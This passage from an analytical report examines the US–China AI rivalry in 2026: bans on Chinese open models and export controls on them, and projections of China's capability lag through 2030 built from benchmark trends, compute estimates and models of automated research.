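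Washington has considered going much further. After K3's release, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that the administration might ban advanced Chinese models, and that the Commerce Department had considered adding several developers to its Entity List the year before. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) adds that officials had weighed supply-chain restrictions and a public warning against using the models. On 24 July, many American technology companies, including most of the leading AI developers, signed an open letter against restricting open models. According to Mozilla, Washington then decided against a ban.

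Putting a Chinese AI company on the US Entity List might have less effect than supporters of listing hope. Z.ai has been on the list since January 2025, and its models were still available on Hugging Face, an American platform, in summer 2026. Listing probably does more to discourage paid deals, because a large cloud company would not want to explain why it shares revenue with a blacklisted supplier. Moonshot therefore has more to lose from being listed than a developer that gives its models away.

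The House committees' proposals from November are narrower. They would bar Chinese models from federal systems, federal contract work and the riskiest parts of critical infrastructure, and have suppliers list the AI models in their products. Foreign companies that sell to the American government would therefore have to check their own software. In support, the committees cite Chinese military records, including a July tender for a cyber training centre that required DeepSeek. DeepSeek may not have been involved, since anyone, including an army, can download open models.

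In August, *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quoted industry experts who called the investigation political and said it would raise costs for American companies and consumers. The Chinese government has an interest in the matter, but the point about costs is sound. According to Bot Mutiny, the best American open model ranked tenth, behind six Chinese models, in the latest independent ranking the committees had seen. A ban at that point would have left American companies with weaker open models or more expensive closed ones.

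A broad ban would also affect customers abroad, because many of them get Chinese models from American clouds. They could still download the weights, but they would have to find another host or run the model themselves, which is where Mozilla's developers reported the most trouble.

American companies are trying to win this market back. Amazon released Ergo, an open-weight model, on 1 December 2026 and presented it as an American alternative to Chinese models. According to The Rundown AI, Ergo passed 65% of the tasks on Amazon's own coding test at a tenth of the cost of Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85%. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher than Ergo on two coding tests. OpenAI, Google and Nvidia also publish open models, though most are smaller, and Europeans can choose Mistral's Large 4.

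Ergo could take customers from K3.1 Pro without beating it, because buyers who chose a Chinese model for being cheap and downloadable may accept a somewhat weaker American one that their lawyers approve in a day. Amazon also runs the largest cloud business, so it can offer Ergo to customers who already rent DeepSeek's models there. One release is too little to judge by, and American companies have published good open models before without keeping up. If Amazon does keep up, Chinese developers will lose much of the advantage of having this part of the market almost to themselves.

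### When a government cuts off supply

The export controls that led Anthropic to switch off Fable and Mythos in June 2026 gave foreign customers a strong reason to want a supplier outside the United States. The Commerce Department required a licence before any foreign person could use the models, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality quickly enough to keep the models running only for Americans, so it shut them off for everyone.

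*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) notes that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access with no warning and no remedy under their contracts. Neil Shah, an analyst at Counterpoint Research, told Fortune (2026) that the cutoff was "a great move for China".

The government soon lifted the controls on Fable, after Anthropic added safeguards, but in early July Mythos was still available only to some trusted American organisations. A foreign bank could have managed without Fable for a few weeks by using an older model. But it now knew the government could withdraw a model overnight, and it would have to plan for that before building anything important on one.

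It is hard to tell how many customers switched because of the order. DeepSeek took first place on OpenRouter about seven weeks later, but Chinese models had been gaining there for months because of their prices, and K3 came out during those seven weeks. Any effect on companies that sign long contracts would take longer to show up.

Beijing then weakened its own companies' case to foreign customers. Potkin (2026), in *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models*, reported on 7 July that the commerce ministry had discussed limiting foreign access to the most advanced models with Alibaba, ByteDance, Z.ai and others. The talks covered both closed and open models. Officials had not decided anything, and the limits might apply only to future releases. In May, a group of Chinese legal experts had proposed a tiered system that would keep the most sensitive models inside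 China.

Fanny Potkin's sources were anonymous, and Moonshot, Alibaba and Tencent all released the weights of major models after the talks. Foreign customers still have to allow for the possibility that China will close its best future models. If it did, the copies already abroad would keep working but slowly become outdated. A model that was five months behind the frontier when a bank downloaded it would be 17 months behind a year later.

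Open weights do give Chinese models one advantage over Fable and Mythos, because neither government can switch off a copy on the customer's own servers. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend keeping such models as a hedge, since few countries could afford to train a frontier model. They also recommend negotiated guarantees of access, local control over the computers that run the models, and shared projects between neighbouring countries. They warn, however, that open models are more exposed to politics than people assume.

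A cautious ministry in Jakarta would use more than one supplier. It could buy an American service for its hardest work and keep a Chinese model on local servers as a backup. The half of Mozilla's developers who use both kinds already do something similar. Chinese developers would gain users but little money, because a downloaded backup usually costs nothing. To earn money from the fear of American cut-offs, they would have to sell the ministry a service it trusts to continue, and Beijing's talks have made that harder.

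## What the gap could be by 2028 to 2030

A ministry in Jakarta that builds a service on a Chinese model in 2027 will probably need that model's successors in 2030, so the lag a few years from now matters more to it than today's lag of about five months. Some analysts estimate the future lag by extending past trends or projecting how much compute each country will have. Others publish forecasts for specific dates, some of which have already passed.

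The simplest projection is that the lag stays within its historical range. According to Epoch AI, it averaged seven months from 2023 to 2025 and varied from four to 14. A supplier four months behind would pass the capability test, but one 14 months behind would clearly fail.

### Extending the trends

In July 2026, scaling01 fitted one trend line to the best American models and another to the best Chinese ones, then extended both. On Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, the Chinese line passes the American one in late 2027. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the lines never cross.

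The ECI trend lines also give an estimate of when Chinese models would match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released to selected partners on 7 April 2026 and scaling01 estimated at 161 points. The Chinese line reaches 161 on 7 March 2027, 11 months after that release, with a 90% range of about nine to 14 months. Moonshot's line reaches that score on 23 December 2026 and Z.ai's on 31 December, both just under nine months after the release.

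The forward lags are this long partly because the frontier had just jumped. A follower that improves steadily needs longer to cover a jump than the time since the leader made it. For example, Epoch AI found that open models in 2026 were on average four months, or 8 points, behind closed ones. According to another Epoch AI series, the frontier has gained 14 points a year since late 2024, and at that pace gaining 8 points would take almost seven months.

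Over several years, small differences in pace matter more than the size of the gap today. If America gains a points a year, China gains c, and the gap today is G points, then

lag in years after t years = (G + (a − c) × t) / a.

Epoch AI's trend line put the frontier at 163.4 on the day K3 came out, and K3 scored 157.3, so the gap, G, is about 6 points. The table holds the American pace at 14 points a year and varies the Chinese pace.

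| Chinese gain per year | Lag in July 2028 | Lag in July 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 points | 9 months | 12 months |
| 14 points | 5 months | 5 months |
| 16 points | 2 months | None, as China passes America in mid-2029 |
| 20 points | None, as China passes America in mid-2027 | None |

The slowest and fastest of these rates both come from real scores. The best Chinese score rose by about 12 points a year from DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 to K3 in July 2026, but by about 20 a year from Kimi K2.5 in January 2026 to K3. The longer period is the better guide because American scores also rose faster in early 2026, by about 18 points a year from February to June, so the 20-point row compares a fast Chinese half-year with an average American one.

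K3 may not have broken the Chinese trend. Mowshowitz pointed out that its preliminary ECI score was exactly on the trend line, although Epoch AI's later score was nearly two points higher.

The pace of progress can also change for all developers at once. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the last such change to April 2024, around the time developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. Before then, the top score had risen by only about 6 points a year. At that rate, it would have been about 144 in June 2026, but Claude Fable 5 scored 162 that month. A forecast for 2030 has to extend the current trend over twice as many years.

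### Why one index shows China overtaking

The two indices place K3 at nearly the same level. From K3's Intelligence Index score, scaling01 predicted an ECI of 158.3, one point above the score Epoch AI later published. But the indices show Chinese models improving at different rates, mainly because they test different things.

Chinese developers had improved fastest at the agent and coding tasks that dominated the Intelligence Index in July, and more slowly on the hard benchmarks that count for more in the ECI. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reports that K3 came first in a ranking of models that write web pages, with 1,679 points to Fable 5's 1,631. But K3 solved about 39% of the hardest problems in the FrontierMath benchmark, while some American models solved close to 90%.

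A score that cannot exceed 100 also makes whoever is behind appear to catch up faster, because the leader has less room to improve. To test this, scaling01 converted the scores to a scale with no upper limit. Moonshot and Z.ai still had the fastest bursts of improvement, so the limit cannot be the main reason for those bursts.

Another reason may be that developers train for the skills the Intelligence Index tests. scaling01 notes that these skills are highly visible and easy to improve with reinforcement learning, which makes them natural targets. Extending the trend from fast progress on such tests can show Chinese models overtaking American ones, even if progress on other skills is slower.

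The forecast of a crossing in late 2027 can no longer be checked properly, because Artificial Analysis has rebuilt the index since July. At first the forecast seemed to be coming true early. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reported that the October model scored above GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 and below only Claude Opus 5.5. The late-October revision then widened the gap between K3.1 Pro and Opus 5.5. In November, Anthropic's next model scored 65, 19 points above K3.1 Pro (Artificial Analysis, *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*).

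Fable 5.2 needed an average of 44 minutes and $26.54 per task to get that score, the highest cost of the 73 models compared. Part of the American lead on hard tasks now comes from using more compute for each answer. A developer short of chips could copy the method but would struggle to offer it to many customers.

### Forecasts that have come due

Several forecasts besides scaling01's dates for Mythos Preview can now be checked against later releases. Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) reported that analysts had not expected a Chinese model as powerful as Fable until early 2027. scaling01 argued that if Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 were already on sale, nobody would be talking about China catching up. In *Prediction*, Dborin forecast that an open model would reach the frontier on 3 December 2026. The State of AI Report, a yearly survey that grades its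 own predictions, forecast in 2025 that a Chinese developer would overtake American developers on a major leaderboard within a year.

| Forecast | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No Fable-level Chinese model until early 2027 | K3.1 Pro passed Fable 5 on the Progress Index in autumn 2026 | Too slow |
| Moonshot reaches Mythos Preview's level on 23 December 2026 | K3.1 Pro had probably reached it in October | Probably too slow |
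| Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 end talk of catching up | K3.1 Pro matched Fable 5.1 on the Progress Index about two months later | Wrong |
| A Chinese developer overtakes on a major leaderboard by autumn 2026 | K3 came first, but only for web development | Doubtful |
| An open model reaches the frontier on 3 December 2026 | The best one was 93 days behind | Wrong |

The evidence on whether K3.1 Pro matched Mythos Preview is indirect, because Epoch AI's September scores predate K3.1 Pro. In Raschka's figures, K3.1 Pro scored higher than Fable 5, which scaling01 had put within a point of Mythos Preview. AISI found K3.1 Pro comparable to Mythos 5, Anthropic's June model, in three simulated network attacks, though neither model completed the hardest one. If K3.1 Pro matched Mythos Preview, the forward lag was six and a half months instead of nine to 11. But Moonshot's models tend to do better on Artificial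 Analysis's tests than on Epoch AI's, so K3.1 Pro's ECI score could still be below 161.

Whether the leaderboard forecast came true depends on how it is graded. The State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) counted K3's first place in web development as a hit. But the same publication's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* had said that a narrow win would not count and that the lead had to cover broad capability and survive routine updates, so the forecast failed by that standard. Of the 69 predictions the publication has graded since 2018, 33 were hits.

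Five forecasts are too few to judge a method by, but their errors follow a pattern. Forecasters expected Chinese models to take longer than they did to reach a fixed level, such as Fable 5's, and some expected them to catch up with the frontier sooner than they have. They made both mistakes because they underestimated how fast AI is improving in both countries. Customers who need a certain level of ability may therefore be able to get it from a Chinese supplier earlier than expected, but those who always need the best model may still have to buy from an American company in 2030.

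### Reasoning from compute

The best-known forecasts based on compute come from the AI Futures Project and Anthropic. China's predicted lag ranges from a few months to two years, mostly because the forecasts rest on different assumptions about what governments will do.

| Forecast | Lag | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, 2025 | 3–6 months through 2028 | Washington enforces chip controls poorly, China pools most of its AI chips in one project by 2027, American companies stay separate, and research secrets keep leaking |
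| Anthropic, May 2026, if governments act | 12–24 months by 2028, and growing | The United States and its allies stop smuggling and remote access, tighten controls on chipmaking tools, and disrupt distillation |
| Anthropic, May 2026, if they don't | A few months in 2028 | Chinese developers keep their access to American chips and keep using American models for distillation and research |

In the AI Futures Project's scenario, China steals American research secrets and finished models but never quite closes the gap. The group's forecast depends heavily on enforcement. With poor enforcement, the group expected the American lead to almost disappear by 2030 and China to make large numbers of its own chips in the early 2030s. With strict enforcement, it expected China to reach that volume only in the late 2030s and America to keep a strong lead beyond 2035.

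The lag has so far stayed within or close to the group's range, although China has not pooled its chips. The forecast was therefore about right for a reason that was not part of it, and it could become wrong if that reason no longer holds.

Anthropic's assumptions have only partly come true since May. Washington has restricted remote access, and Nvidia has stopped its licensed sales to China. But smuggling continues, and distillation is hard to prevent.

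A rough calculation can test Anthropic's figure of 12–24 months. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, as guessed earlier, America's current advantage of about eight to one would equal a lead of 11 months. The measured lag is about five or six months, so Chinese developers make up roughly five months through efficiency, distillation and other means.

In Rhodium's scenarios for 2030, the American advantage in compute ranges from 3:1 to 17:1, which would be worth six to 15 months. Chinese developers would be that far behind if they could no longer make up any of the gap, and about one to ten months behind if they still made up five months. Anthropic's lower figure of 12 months is therefore plausible with strict enforcement. Its upper figure of 24 months would require a hundredfold advantage in compute, far beyond any of Rhodium's scenarios, unless the lead in compute also produced a lead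 in methods.

### How much a month of lag is worth

A lag can stay the same in months while the difference between the models grows. One way to see this is to measure a model by the length of the tasks it can finish, meaning how long a person would need for a task that the model completes half the time. For software work, scaling01 says, that length doubles about every four months. A model that is L months behind can then handle tasks shorter by a factor of

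2^(L / doubling time).

A seven-month lag with a four-month doubling time gives 2^(7/4), or about 3.4. A 4.4-month lag with a slower doubling time of 5.5 months gives 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74. Suppose the best American model can now finish a task that takes a person eight hours:

| | Lag of 7 months, doubling every 4 | Lag of 4.4 months, doubling every 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| American model now | 8 hours | 8 hours |
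| Chinese model now | 2.4 hours | 4.6 hours |
| American model in two years | 512 hours | 165 hours |
| Chinese model in two years | 152 hours | 95 hours |
| Difference now | 5.6 hours | 3.4 hours |
| Difference in two years | 360 hours | 70 hours |

With the longer lag, the difference grows from most of a working day to nine 40-hour weeks, even though the lag and the ratio stay the same. At the faster doubling rate, Anthropic's lead of 12–24 months would amount to a factor of 8 to 64.

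Whether the gap matters to customers depends on the work they have. A bank whose longest job takes a person two days would soon be able to give it to either the American or the Chinese model. A drug company with a six-month research project would have a strong reason to pay for the American one. As both models improve, the work that only the American model can do becomes more ambitious, but it may also become a smaller share of what most customers want done.

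### If AI takes over AI research

The deepest disagreement about 2030 is what happens when AI models do most of the work of building better ones. The argument that a lead in compute would then run away goes like this:

1. AI researchers run on chips, so a company with more chips can employ more of them and test more of their ideas.
2. More experiments lead to better training methods, which get more out of the same chips.
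3. Better models then make better researchers, and the cycle repeats.
4. A company with fewer chips goes through each cycle more slowly, so it falls further behind every time.

Anthropic predicts that the American lead would keep growing. It argues that better methods multiply the value of compute but cannot replace it, because finding them takes compute too.

A simple model shows how much depends on the fourth step. Suppose an American company automates its research, and a Chinese one does the same L months later. If automated research moves k times as fast at the American company, the Chinese company will reach the level the American one had after T months with a lag of

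L + T × (k − 1) months.

With L at five months and T at a year, the lag stays at five months if both companies move at the same speed. It grows to 11 months if the American company is one and a half times as fast, and to 17 if it is twice as fast. Automation therefore doesn't lengthen the lag if it speeds up both companies equally, but each month of lag then represents more progress. In the AI Futures Project's extreme case, AI speeds up research 25-fold, so a five-month lead would equal more than ten years of progress at the old pace.

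The case for a more stable lag is that copying will stay easier than discovery. When the American company's AI researchers discover new methods, Chinese developers can learn some of them from published work, from people who change jobs, and from the finished models. Chinese developers can also use their own models as researchers a few months later. In Cloutier and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek V3 scored 94.1 points in December 2024, nearly matching the 95.5 points of GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released seven months earlier. If enough methods leak to bring k back towards one, the lag stops growing.

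The AI Futures Project expects automated research to speed up enormously but still forecasts a lag of only three to six months through 2028. It thinks security will improve but not enough to stop leaks by then, partly because many researchers would quit if their employer moved them to a military base and took away their phones. The State of AI Report predicts that an AI-led attack will steal a leading developer's complete model by autumn 2027. Such a theft could temporarily eliminate the lag, but the thief would still need chips to run and improve the model.

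Copying would become harder if American companies stopped selling their best models. A company could keep its strongest model for its own research and sell a weaker one. Outsiders could not distil the stronger model's answers and would know little about what to imitate. The lag between publicly available models might then stay at five months while the lag between the best models grew to a year or more. Governments can also keep models off the open market. According to Fortune, the US government at first told OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to trusted partners.

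There is no sign yet of a runaway lead. Epoch AI's index rose in a nearly straight line from late 2024 to June 2026, and by Raschka's measure, Moonshot's lag at the release of its weights fell from 95 days for K3 to 64 days for K3.1 Pro. This is only weak evidence for the gradual view, because people still directed most of the research behind those models, the newest chip rules had not taken effect, and nobody outside the companies can measure their unreleased models.

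Better evidence should arrive in 2027. Epoch AI's trend gives a 90% range of 166 to 176 points for a new frontier model at the start of the year, so a score well above that would suggest progress had sped up again. The State of AI Report also predicts that by autumn, an AI team that sets its own agenda will beat human-led research given the same time and compute. If that happens and Chinese models still match American ones within about six months, the argument for a runaway lead will look much weaker.

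A runaway American lead would limit a Chinese supplier to work that doesn't need the newest models. A Chinese model that was 18 months behind in 2030 would still be far better than anything on sale in 2026, and many customers would be content with it if it were cheap and they could run it themselves. Anthropic therefore seems to overstate the effect when it expects that a large enough American lead would leave Chinese companies competing only in a small group of autocracies. But the supplier would lose the customers who pay most, and with them much of the money for its next model.

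If progress stays gradual and copying models stays cheap, a Chinese supplier should remain within a few months of the frontier, and customers will choose mainly on price, service and trust. Like its American rivals, the supplier would then face competitors that could copy its models just as cheaply. Nathan Lambert expects the long-run gap to depend more on economics than on ability, since developers need real revenue to attract more investment (*My bets on open models, mid-2026*, Interconnects, 2026). Even a Chinese company that matched the frontier every six months until 2030 could then lack the money to continue.
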